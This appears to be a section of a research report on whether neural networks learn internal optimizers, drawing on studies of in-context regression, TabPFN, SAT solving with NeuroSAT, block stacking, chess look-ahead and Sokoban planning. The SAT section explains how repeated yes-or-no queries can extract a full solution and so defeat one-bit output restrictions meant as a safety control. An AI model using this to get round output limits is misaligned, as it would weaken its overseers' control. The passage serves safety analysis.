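A network that can carry out a step of gradient descent will not necessarily learn to do so. To test whether one would, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random functions with ten coefficients and ten examples each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient-descent step, even on inputs larger than any in training. They also compared the trained parameters with ones they had worked out by hand. After a simple rescaling, averaging the two sets did not increase the error. This is much stronger evidence than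 matching predictions, because different methods can give the same answers.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Trained networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient-descent steps and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. But to match a five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune this variant separately for each layer, and averaging the parameters now reduced performance somewhat. The match was also worse for standard attention. All of these networks were small, and the data in the main experiments contained no noise.

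Later work supports the view that transformers use an iterative method, but often finds one faster than gradient descent. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices. The networks learned the same update rule under three different sets of constraints on data and computation. The rule has second-order convergence: once the error is small, each step roughly squares it, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about linear regression by reading a prediction out of each layer.

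Logistic regression, where the answer is one of two categories instead of a number, provides further support. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a single-layer transformer learned a form of gradient-descent step for this problem, and that its parameters had the structure the theory predicted. But the transformer was trained to imitate gradient descent, so the result is better evidence that training can produce this method than that it would do so without that target.

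Other networks learn a formula instead of an iterative method. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, argues that it is still unclear whether training produces the algorithms that researchers build by hand. Hagiwara trained a two-layer transformer to fit straight lines and found that it mainly used the least-squares formula. Linear attention cannot directly perform the division in this formula, but the network could do it with its normalization step. The training may have encouraged this solution, because the target was the least-squares answer itself and a penalty discouraged unnecessary parameters.

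The number of steps available also limits what a network can do. In most earlier work, transformers that answered immediately did what amounted to one gradient-descent step. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) compares such transformers with ones that write out intermediate estimates of the coefficients, which lets even a shallow network take many steps. Developers who wanted to discourage this kind of internal fitting could therefore restrict both the number of layers and the room for intermediate results.

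### A deployed system: TabPFN

TabPFN, a family of models from Prior Labs, does in-context learning on tables. A user supplies a table in which the value to predict is known for some rows, and the model predicts it for the rest without further training. A hospital could use it to estimate how long patients will stay, and a bank could use it, with the same parameters, to estimate losses on loans.

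*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers train the model. They write a program that generates artificial datasets, and the model learns to predict rows held back from each one. The original version drew its datasets from several kinds of generator, including random networks of cause and effect. The developers designed the training objective so that successful training brings the model's output close to a weighted average over every function the program could have generated, with more weight on those that fit the table. This resembles the memorizing predictor of Raventós and colleagues, but with a practically endless supply of functions instead of a fixed list.

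The current version came out in September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives its limits as one million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version. A single set of 220 million parameters handles both regression and classification. The TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The general model, which was not fine-tuned on time series, also forecasts them better than an earlier TabPFN system built for that purpose.

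TabPFN-3.5 does not replace every other method. On BeyondArena, a benchmark with more difficult data, tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still do best on very large tables, on predictions about later periods, and on groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs notes that table size accounts for part of this. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competitors on later periods and new groups.

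Fitting a new function to each table may not require a long internal calculation. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested this on the previous version, TabPFN-3, which has a stack of 24 blocks, each containing an attention layer. They kept one block and replaced the other 23 with a single linear map (plus a constant). On a set of hospital records, this lowered the model's score by 0.009, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the eight models they studied, replacing half of the blocks lowered the score on the typical dataset by at most 0.002.

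This result makes it less likely that TabPFN-3 depends on a long chain of improvements like the one in the table above, but it doesn't rule out iteration. Cannistraci and Vogt usually fitted the linear map to each dataset by running the full model first, so the map could contain some of the results of the blocks it replaced. When they removed the blocks without replacing them, most of the models fell to chance. They also left intact the layers before the 24 blocks, where much of TabPFN-3's processing happens, and they tested only classification.

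### Does a high policy count favor a learned optimizer?

You can infer almost nothing about which kind of regression a model has to do from the output format and objective. The two simple tasks below share both of these, and differ most in policy count.

| Measure | One fixed function | A new linear function in each input | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input domain | A few numbers | A few lists of numbers | Tables on almost any subject |
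| Output format | One number | One number | A number or category, with probabilities |
| Objective | Accuracy of the output | Accuracy of the output | Accuracy of the output |
| Policy count | 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Algorithm count | 1 | 1 | Unclear |

The number of algorithms counted for TabPFN depends on how general a single procedure can be. Averaging all the functions that could have produced a table is one procedure, but nobody can carry it out exactly for realistic tables. If a tester requires the best available result for every table, one practical method is not enough, because conventional networks still perform better on some tables.

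The experiment by Raventós and colleagues supports part of the hypothesis that training favors a learned optimizer when the policy count is high and the algorithm count is low. When they increased only the number of functions, keeping the network, output format, objective and amount of training data the same, the transformer switched from recalling functions to fitting new ones. The effect of weight decay also fits the compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues, since a general method takes less space than a list of 30,000 functions.

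However, a general method is not necessarily an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires a search. A network that calculates 10/5 = 2 finds the best slope without considering any other. Gradient descent fits this definition better because it improves an estimate step by step, and von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. But the network in the worked example never calculates the total error it is reducing and never compares two slopes.

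The memorizing predictor fits the definition at least as well. It takes a list of candidate functions, scores each one against the examples and favors the best. If the transformer did this when M was small and used a formula when M was large, increasing the policy count replaced a search with a calculation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this happened.

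The evidence therefore supports a weaker hypothesis, that a high policy count and a low algorithm count favor a general method, which need not be a search if a direct calculation will do. Linear regression is a poor test of the original hypothesis because it can be solved by direct calculation. It is a separate question whether a model that only fits functions to data would be dangerous, even if it did search.

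The role of the algorithm count remains largely untested, because these experiments mostly varied the number of functions within one family. A better test would hold that number fixed and mix in families that need different methods, such as waves and logical rules. Cannistraci and Vogt's results hint at what might happen. Averaged over six of their models, keeping only one block caused the largest loss, 0.128, on monks-2, a dataset whose categories follow a logical rule about the columns.

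## Satisfiability: a yes-or-no answer that can require search

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The output is a yes or no, and the only objective is to answer correctly. A task can hardly be narrower in its output and objective. But while a short calculation solves linear regression, nobody has a similar shortcut for SAT, and programs usually solve it by searching through possible combinations.

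Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ana, Ben and Cleo (a, b and c). There are four conditions, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

- At least one of Ana and Ben must come: a ∨ b.
- Ana will come only if Cleo does: ¬a ∨ c.
- Ben and Cleo cannot both come: ¬b ∨ ¬c.
- Ana will come only if Ben does: ¬a ∨ b.

Each condition is a clause, and the formula is true if every clause is true. If Ana comes, Cleo and Ben must both come, which the third condition forbids. So Ana cannot come. The first condition then requires Ben, and the third rules out Cleo. Inviting only Ben meets all four conditions, so the answer is yes. If the host adds a fifth condition, that at least one of Ana and Cleo must come (a ∨ c), the answer becomes no.

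Three variables have only eight combinations of values, but each extra variable doubles the number. With 40 variables there are about 1.1 trillion.

### Why one bit does not limit difficulty

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. This means that if a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution to a problem, the search for a solution can be turned into a SAT formula (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, 2018).

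This works because a circuit of simple logic gates can carry out the check, and a few clauses can describe each gate. For example, the clauses ¬z ∨ x, ¬z ∨ y and z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y make z true exactly when x and y are both true. One more clause requires the circuit to output "valid". The formula does not fix the circuit's input, so it is satisfiable exactly when some input passes the check.

A school can therefore ask whether any timetable avoids giving a teacher two classes at once, and a chip designer can ask whether any input makes a circuit fail. Both questions can be written as formulas, and the answer to each is yes or no. Conventional solvers can handle some practical problems with millions of variables, as Selsam and colleagues note, but they fail on other formulas. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report that the best of 26 sequential solvers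 solved 327 of 400 formulas and did not settle the other 73 within the limit of 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes) each.

This difficulty comes from having to handle many formulas. For any single formula, one of the fixed answers "yes" and "no" would be correct, just as "answer 2" was enough for two divisions.

A bare yes or no is also hard to verify. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* require solvers in the main track to output more than this one-bit answer. A solver that answers yes must also give values for the variables that satisfy the formula, and one that answers no must supply a proof, which can be very long.

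### Recovering a solution from yes-or-no answers

A user who can only get one bit at a time can still obtain a full solution by asking about modified versions of the formula. The host could find the guest list with four questions:

1. Is there any guest list that meets the conditions? Yes.
2. Is there one that includes Ana? No, so leave Ana out.
3. Is there one without Ana that includes Ben? Yes, so invite Ben.
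4. Is there one without Ana that includes both Ben and Cleo? No, so leave Cleo out.

Finding a satisfying assignment for a formula with n variables takes at most n + 1 yes-or-no questions. The variables could encode text. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character plan takes 16,000 variables and therefore at most 16,001 questions. This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on restricting an AI's answers to one bit, unless they also restrict the number of questions.

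The method needs accurate answers. If a system is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 41 correct answers in a row is about 1 in 800. However, the user can catch a wrong solution by checking it against the original formula.

### Different formulas favor different solvers

The hand solution above used backtracking, which tries a value, follows its consequences, and goes back if they conflict. Local search starts with any combination of values and changes one variable at a time, usually to make more clauses true. If the host starts with nobody invited, only the first condition fails, and local search can fix it in one step by adding Ben. But with the fifth condition added, local search would keep changing the list forever, because it cannot establish that no solution exists. Backtracking would rule out every list with Ana, then every list without Ana,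 and stop.

The best method therefore depends on the formula, and a user often cannot tell in advance which one to run. John Rice called this the algorithm selection problem in 1976. One response is a portfolio, a program that contains several solvers and chooses among them. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a portfolio that learns to predict how long each solver will take.

SATzilla uses ridge regression, trained on runs of every candidate solver on a set of formulas, to predict the logarithm of each solver's running time from features of the formula. Given a new formula, it first runs two solvers for a few seconds in case the problem is easy. If neither solves it, SATzilla computes the features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. On a mixture of industrial, handmade and random formulas, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for the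 best single solver.

A perfect selector would do better still. *Virtual best solver* is the name for a hypothetical program that always picks the best available solver for each instance. *Comparing Algorithm Selection Approaches on Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023) treats the gap between it and the single best solver as an indication of how much selection could gain. The SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012) allow a comparison on three kinds of formula, with 600 formulas of each kind:

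| Formulas | Best single-engine entrant | SATzilla | Virtual best solver | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 475 (glucose) | 531 | 568 | 60% |
| Hard combinatorial | 367 (clasp) | 476 | 529 | 67% |
| Random, all satisfiable | 423 (CCASat) | 321 | 558 | None |

Solvers that did well on one kind of formula could do badly on another. CCASat came first on random formulas but solved only 184 of the hard combinatorial ones, partly because it uses local search and cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. A solver called march solved 217 hard combinatorial formulas but only 37 from applications.

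SATzilla did worse than CCASat on random formulas, probably because CCASat was a rival entry and not among the solvers SATzilla could choose from. In *SATzilla Results*, an analysis of the 2011 competition, SATzilla could choose among that year's solvers, and it closed 90.1% of the gap on random formulas but only 27.7% on application formulas. In *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, Shavit and Hoos (2024) updated the program that computes SATzilla's features and report that this closed up to 15 times as much of the gap on recent competition formulas.

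### Does the gap measure algorithm count?

If the gap is zero, one solver matches the whole collection, so the algorithm count is effectively one. A large gap is harder to interpret, because it can arise without any difference in method. Suppose a solver makes random choices and has a 50% chance of solving each formula in time. Two independent runs will solve 75% of formulas between them, a gap of 25 percentage points even though both runs use the same algorithm.

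The gap can also be too small, because developers often put several methods into one program, which narrows the gap without reducing the number of methods. All the winning solvers in the main track of the 2020 SAT Competition periodically ran local search alongside their main procedure. SAtRes (2026), the website of a solver research group in Karlsruhe, reports that the sequential winner in 2026 combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula. For example, if ten delivery vans are identical, the solver doesn't need to consider every way of swapping them.

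Developers don't always need a mixture to win, either. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) describes that year's parallel winner as "not a portfolio solver".

A more direct measure is the number of solvers needed to cover a set of formulas. In the 2020 main track, 48 solvers together solved 316 formulas, and the best one solved 264, or 84%. When solvers are added one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most formulas, it takes two to reach 90%, four to reach 95% and eleven to reach 100%. As in the dot test, the number of algorithms needed depends on the tester's tolerance. Eleven is probably too high a count of distinct methods, since several of these solvers were versions of the same program.

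The gap also depends on the time limit. With unlimited time and memory, backtracking alone can solve every formula, so the algorithm count of SAT is one. The count rises above one only if a solution has to be found soon enough to be useful. The gap is therefore a reasonable way to compare two sets of formulas under the same solvers and time limit, but it does not give the number of algorithms a task requires.

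### NeuroSAT

People designed the search procedures in these solvers. Selsam and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn one from training that scored only its yes-or-no answers. They trained the network, NeuroSAT, on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

To make the formulas, they added random clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable, then created a satisfiable version by reversing one variable in the last clause. In the guest-list example, adding a ∨ c makes the formula unsatisfiable, while adding a ∨ ¬c leaves it satisfiable. Because the two versions are almost identical, counting clauses or using other simple statistics would do little to help the network tell them apart.

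NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. In each round, it updates every list using the lists connected to it in the formula. After 26 rounds, it combines them into a single output. On new formulas with 40 variables, this output was correct 85% of the time (96% on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones).

On a satisfiable formula, the output typically stayed at a low-confidence "no" for several rounds, then switched abruptly to a confident "yes". At the same point, the lists of numbers for the variables and their negations separated into two clusters, one for "true" and one for "false". Selsam and colleagues could read a correct solution from these clusters for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. The network's training data included no solutions, and recovering one took a single run instead of the 41 separate questions.

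NeuroSAT could also solve larger problems if it ran for longer. It solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, but 25% in about four times as many rounds. Selsam and colleagues then tested it on 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded problems about small graphs, such as coloring the points so that connected points have different colors. It solved 85% of them in 512 rounds, even though it had been trained only on random formulas.

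The same design learned to do something different when trained on other data. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network, NeuroUNSAT, on formulas where every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions. It reached 100% accuracy, apparently by recognizing those contradictions instead of looking for a solution, and they did not expect it to recognize other contradictions. Both networks had the same output format and objective, and both trained on formulas with up to 40 variables. The main difference was that NeuroUNSAT could complete its task by memorizing three patterns, which would not have helped the first network with its own task.

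This fits the hypothesis that training favors search when instances require varied solutions. But NeuroSAT's design repeats the same update many times, which makes an iterative method easy to learn, so this is not a clean test. When Selsam and colleagues tried a more standard network that read the clauses as a sequence, they could not get it to beat chance even on its training data.

NeuroSAT's design proved useful for guiding conventional solvers, though NeuroSAT itself was never a practical replacement for them. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) reports that the solver MiniSat solved 10% more problems from the 2018 competition when a network of this type helped choose which variables to try first.

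### What the networks compute

Selsam and colleagues concluded that NeuroSAT had learned to search, but did not identify its algorithm. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) connected such networks to known approximation methods, including ones that replace true and false with continuous values. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) extended this explanation.

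For the guest list, such a method can let a, b and c take any value from 0 to 1 and score the clause a ∨ b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 if either variable is 1 and 0 if both are 0. It scores the other clauses in the same way, using 1 − a for ¬a. Every variable starts at 0.5, and the method repeatedly moves each one in the direction that raises the total score, by 0.2 times the slope.

| Step | a (Ana) | b (Ben) | c (Cleo) | Total score |
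|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |

The values settle on inviting only Ben, and a score of 4 means that all four clauses are true.

The trained networks use lists of 64 numbers instead of one number per variable, but they improve in a similar way. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that the number of unsatisfied clauses fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The networks sometimes got stuck, and rerunning them from a different random start helped. A network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, but only 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. Training on up to 100 variables raised the success rate at 400 variables to 36.5%.

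Mojžíšek and colleagues describe this as optimization at two levels, in which training adjusts the network's parameters and the network then adjusts the variables' values to satisfy more clauses. This is very close to Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between a base optimizer and a learned optimizer. The evidence is stronger than for linear regression, but it comes mostly from watching the networks run. Mojžíšek and colleagues have not yet derived the update rule from a trained network's parameters, so the score the network appears to maximize remains an inference.

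### How narrow is satisfiability?

SAT has a narrow objective because only the correctness of the answer counts. Its inputs are narrow in form, since each is a logical formula, but these formulas can represent anything from school timetables to chip designs.

The number of policies depends on whether a policy is an answer or a solution. If it is an answer, there are only two policies, "yes" and "no" (N = 2), and with the earlier numbers the toy model predicts one bit of search, which is almost none. If it is a combination of values that satisfies the formula, 40 variables allow up to 1.1 trillion policies, and the toy model predicts as much search as the training budget allows. NeuroSAT's behavior fits the second count much better, even though its training only scored the yes-or-no answer. So to estimate how much a task favors search, developers need to count both the possible outputs and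 the solutions a system has to find to produce them.

Output format is a poor definition of narrowness because it doesn't limit the work needed to produce the answer. NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT both output one bit, but NeuroSAT appears to search for solutions, while NeuroUNSAT appears to recognize three patterns. A single answer gives a user at most one bit of information, but for a problem with 40 variables, 41 accurate answers are enough to recover a whole solution.

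## Block stacking and chess: how the objective changes the solution

Changing the objective can turn a task that a short rule solves into one that seems to require search, even if the inputs and outputs stay the same. Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research, is a simple example. Labeled blocks stand in stacks on a table, and the player has to rearrange them into a given set of stacks. In each move, the player takes the top block from a stack and puts it on the table or another stack. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million arrangements.

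### Any plan or the shortest plan

If the objective is only to reach the goal, one rule solves every block-stacking puzzle. The rule is to move every misplaced block, and any block above it, to the table, then move them to their places in order (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021, *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*).

Suppose A stands on B, and beside them C stands on D, which stands on E. The goal is to have A on E in one stack, and D on C on B in the other. B and E are already in place. The rule moves A, C and D to the table and then moves each to its place, which takes six moves. The shortest plan takes four:

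1. Move A to the table.
2. Move C onto B.
3. Move D onto C.
4. Move A onto E.

Three moves are not enough, because A, C and D all have to move and none of them can go straight to its place at the start. At least one must therefore move twice. The choice of which one affects the length of the plan, and clearing C and D out of A's way first leads to a plan with five moves.

In a large puzzle, many blocks obstruct one another, and setting one aside may free several others. If a player can set aside or leave each of 30 blocks, there are about a billion combinations. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, note that finding shortest plans in Blocksworld is intractable, so no rule that decides each move in polynomial time can always find them. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. As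 with SAT, this limit assumes that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

How long a plan the tester accepts also matters. Every misplaced block has to move at least once, and the simple rule moves it at most twice, so the rule's plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. If the tester accepts plans of that length, this one quick rule solves the task.

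Both objectives look only at the output. What differs is how good the plan has to be.

### When one rule covers every instance

Planning researchers call a rule a general policy if it solves every instance in some class. In block stacking, the number of blocks and their names change from one puzzle to the next, so the rule has to choose moves using features that every instance has rather than follow a fixed list.

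In an example from Francès and colleagues, a mechanical gripper has to uncover a block called x. The policy's two features are whether the gripper is holding a block and the number of blocks above x, written n.

- If the gripper is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block so that n falls.
- If the gripper is holding a block and n is above zero, put the block down without changing n.

The second rule prevents the gripper from putting the block back above x. Since n falls in each round, the policy uncovers x however tall the stack is.

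Ståhlberg and colleagues explain that a policy is certain to reach the goal if it gives a move in every non-goal state and its moves never lead into a loop or a dead end. Blocksworld has no dead ends because the player can undo any move.

Francès and colleagues also wrote a program that finds such policies. It generates a large pool of features and searches for the simplest set that solves a few small puzzles, and this search is itself a variant of SAT. In all their experiments they allowed plans up to twice the minimum length, because many kinds of puzzle have no compact general policy that is always optimal. Ståhlberg and colleagues found that the same conflict between generality and optimality caused some of the failures of neural networks they had trained to find general policies. They overcame these failures by changing what training minimized.

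Training can also penalize a simple rule by comparing it with a planner. *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a walker who has to cross a forest by any route that avoids water. Following the marked trail and climbing over any rocks always works. But a planner's routes often leave the trail, so this policy scores badly if the score measures agreement with those routes. Training a model on that score would reward something closer to route planning, which the task doesn't require.

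In the toy model, the policy count N for Blocksworld depends on the objective. When a policy has to decide quickly, N is 1 if any plan will do, and the model predicts almost no search. If the plan must be the shortest, no single quick policy is enough, so N is large and the model predicts much more search. With unlimited time, the algorithm count is one for both objectives, as with SAT.

### Chess without built-in search

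Chess has one board, six kinds of piece and a single aim. A list of 1,968 moves covers every position, so specifying a move takes less than 11 bits. But nobody knows a short rule for choosing good moves, and conventional programs rely on search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 27,000 ways to play the next three turns and about 810,000 ways to play the next four.

In 2019, the best chess programs combined a hand-written search with learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that if a plain network could learn to play well without the hand-written search, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation, which would make it a learned optimizer.

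Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a strong network of roughly this kind. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a search-based chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

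The network evaluates one move per pass. To choose a move, a short hand-written program runs the network on each of the roughly 30 legal moves and picks the one with the highest estimate. The program does not examine the opponent's replies.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the network with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that normally combines a network with search. Leela's policy network, which suggests moves, can also play without search. The Elo ratings below come from games the programs played against each other.

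| Player | Searches future positions? | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It cannot have done this by memorizing positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But explicit search is still a large advantage. Stockfish is rated about 400 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 91% against the transformer.

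The transformer also had help finishing games, because when several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. If its estimated chance of winning was above 99% for each of its top five moves, and Stockfish's evaluations confirmed this, Stockfish selected one of the five.

These results show that a network can play well without built-in search, but they don't show how. One clue comes from smaller models with a fixed number of parameters, whose accuracy on puzzles rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, then slipped to 79.5% with 32. An internal search would need several layers to work through moves in sequence, but many other computations would also need several layers.

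### Evidence of look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test how much each square matters to the choice of move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these seemed most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though no piece lands there until the third move.

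To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the original solution was no longer best. They then copied the numbers for one square from that run into a run on the original position. Doing this in layer 10 for the square of the third move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares of the first move, the third move and the alteration, the most influential square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

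They also found an attention component that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. They set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a simple classifier to read the third move's square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random parameters.

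Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the signs for the seventh were faint.

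This partly supports the 2019 expectation, but it is not a clean test because both networks learned from programs that search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on Stockfish's estimates, and the Leela network learned to match the results of Leela's own search. A network that learned only from wins and losses might have developed differently.

### Search or many heuristics?

The rival explanation is that these networks have learned a vast number of heuristics, each tied to a pattern on the board. For example, a knight is often strong when it attacks two pieces at once (a fork), and a network could recognize that pattern without working out what happens next. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied forks in Maia, a network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. Deeper layers mattered more when Maia imitated stronger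 players. This could reflect longer calculation or just more refined patterns.

Pattern recognition can do better than a shallow search. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, and a search may have to go very deep to establish that no attack succeeds. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a 240-million-parameter network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

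Evidence that a network represents future moves doesn't show that it plans, because a heuristic can include future moves too. "If the pawn takes the knight, the rook can give checkmate on the open file" is a pattern with three moves in it. Cruz acknowledges being unable to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Some of Cruz's results suggest a general method, since similar mechanisms handle the third, fifth and seventh moves. Other results suggest specialized mechanisms. The attention component that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if checkmate follows, and other components matter more in other positions.

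A better test is to find positions where search and heuristics would lead to different moves. Any search that tries every legal move and recognizes checkmate will find a checkmate in one. Lin, Jin and colleagues describe a position in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) where a newer Leela network gave the checkmating move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. When they removed one of White's pawns that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the checkmating move's probability rose to 91.7%. This is only one position, but the result is hard to explain if the network was searching even one move ahead there.

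Lin and colleagues also compared the internal features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only about 7%, so the network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel. A search over several options could produce this pattern, but so could separate heuristics for each move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found look-ahead and heuristics in conflict in the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Most of these puzzles (87.3%) required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network still showed signs of look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the influence of the opponent's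 threats in a late layer, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the same puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A simple program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have chosen correctly in those cases. Any look-ahead inside the network is therefore not a reliable substitute for even this short search.

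Unfamiliar positions provide another test, because a search can use the rules of the game where learned patterns no longer apply. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose Stockfish's preferred move in one pass. They then entered it in tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish:

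- In standard chess, it came third of six.
- In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, it came fifth.
- In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. Black wins this game by capturing every white piece.

The network still made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde, so it had learned the rules more thoroughly than the strategy. This favors the heuristic explanation, but not decisively. A network that searched internally would also play badly if its learned evaluation was wrong for the new positions. And against opponents on Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in standard chess (1,550), perhaps because people also rely on familiar openings.

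Horde is difficult partly because it changes Black's objective. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play it because the engine's goal is checkmate and White has no king, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version made for chess variants. Hand-written search therefore doesn't automatically adapt to a new objective either, but a programmer can change the goal without retraining the whole system.

### Sokoban

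The evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike in Blocksworld, reaching the goal at all can require planning.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that carries information from each step to the next. They found an internal representation of a plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps.

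At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before a push it cannot undo. Taufeeque and colleagues show that training rewards this behavior. They also extended the trained network to much larger puzzles than it had trained on. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), describes the planning mechanism in terms of channels that represent paths and small filters that extend a plan.

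Hubinger and colleagues had expected learned optimizers to be more likely in models with memory, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation. The chess transformers have to finish their computation in 15 or 16 layers, while the Sokoban network can keep improving its plan as it goes, much as NeuroSAT solved more formulas when it ran for longer. The difference between the games may therefore come as much from the networks as from the tasks.

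### Chess and Blocksworld on the four measures

Chess is narrow in its inputs, outputs and objective. Every input is a position on the same board, every output is one move from a fixed list, and the only aim is to win. But its policy count is enormous if a policy is a fixed move for each position. The 10 million games that Ruoss and colleagues used contained about 530 million different positions. The algorithm count can be as low as one, because the same tree search works in every position.

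This combination should most favor learned optimizers, and it did produce networks that look ahead. It is still unclear whether those networks are learned optimizers. Cruz found signs that Leela's network compares lines of play, but nobody has identified the internal criterion it would use to compare them, and the network sometimes misses a checkmate that a very short search would find. For now, the network is best described as a mixture of limited look-ahead and many heuristics, with the heuristics sometimes overriding the look-ahead.

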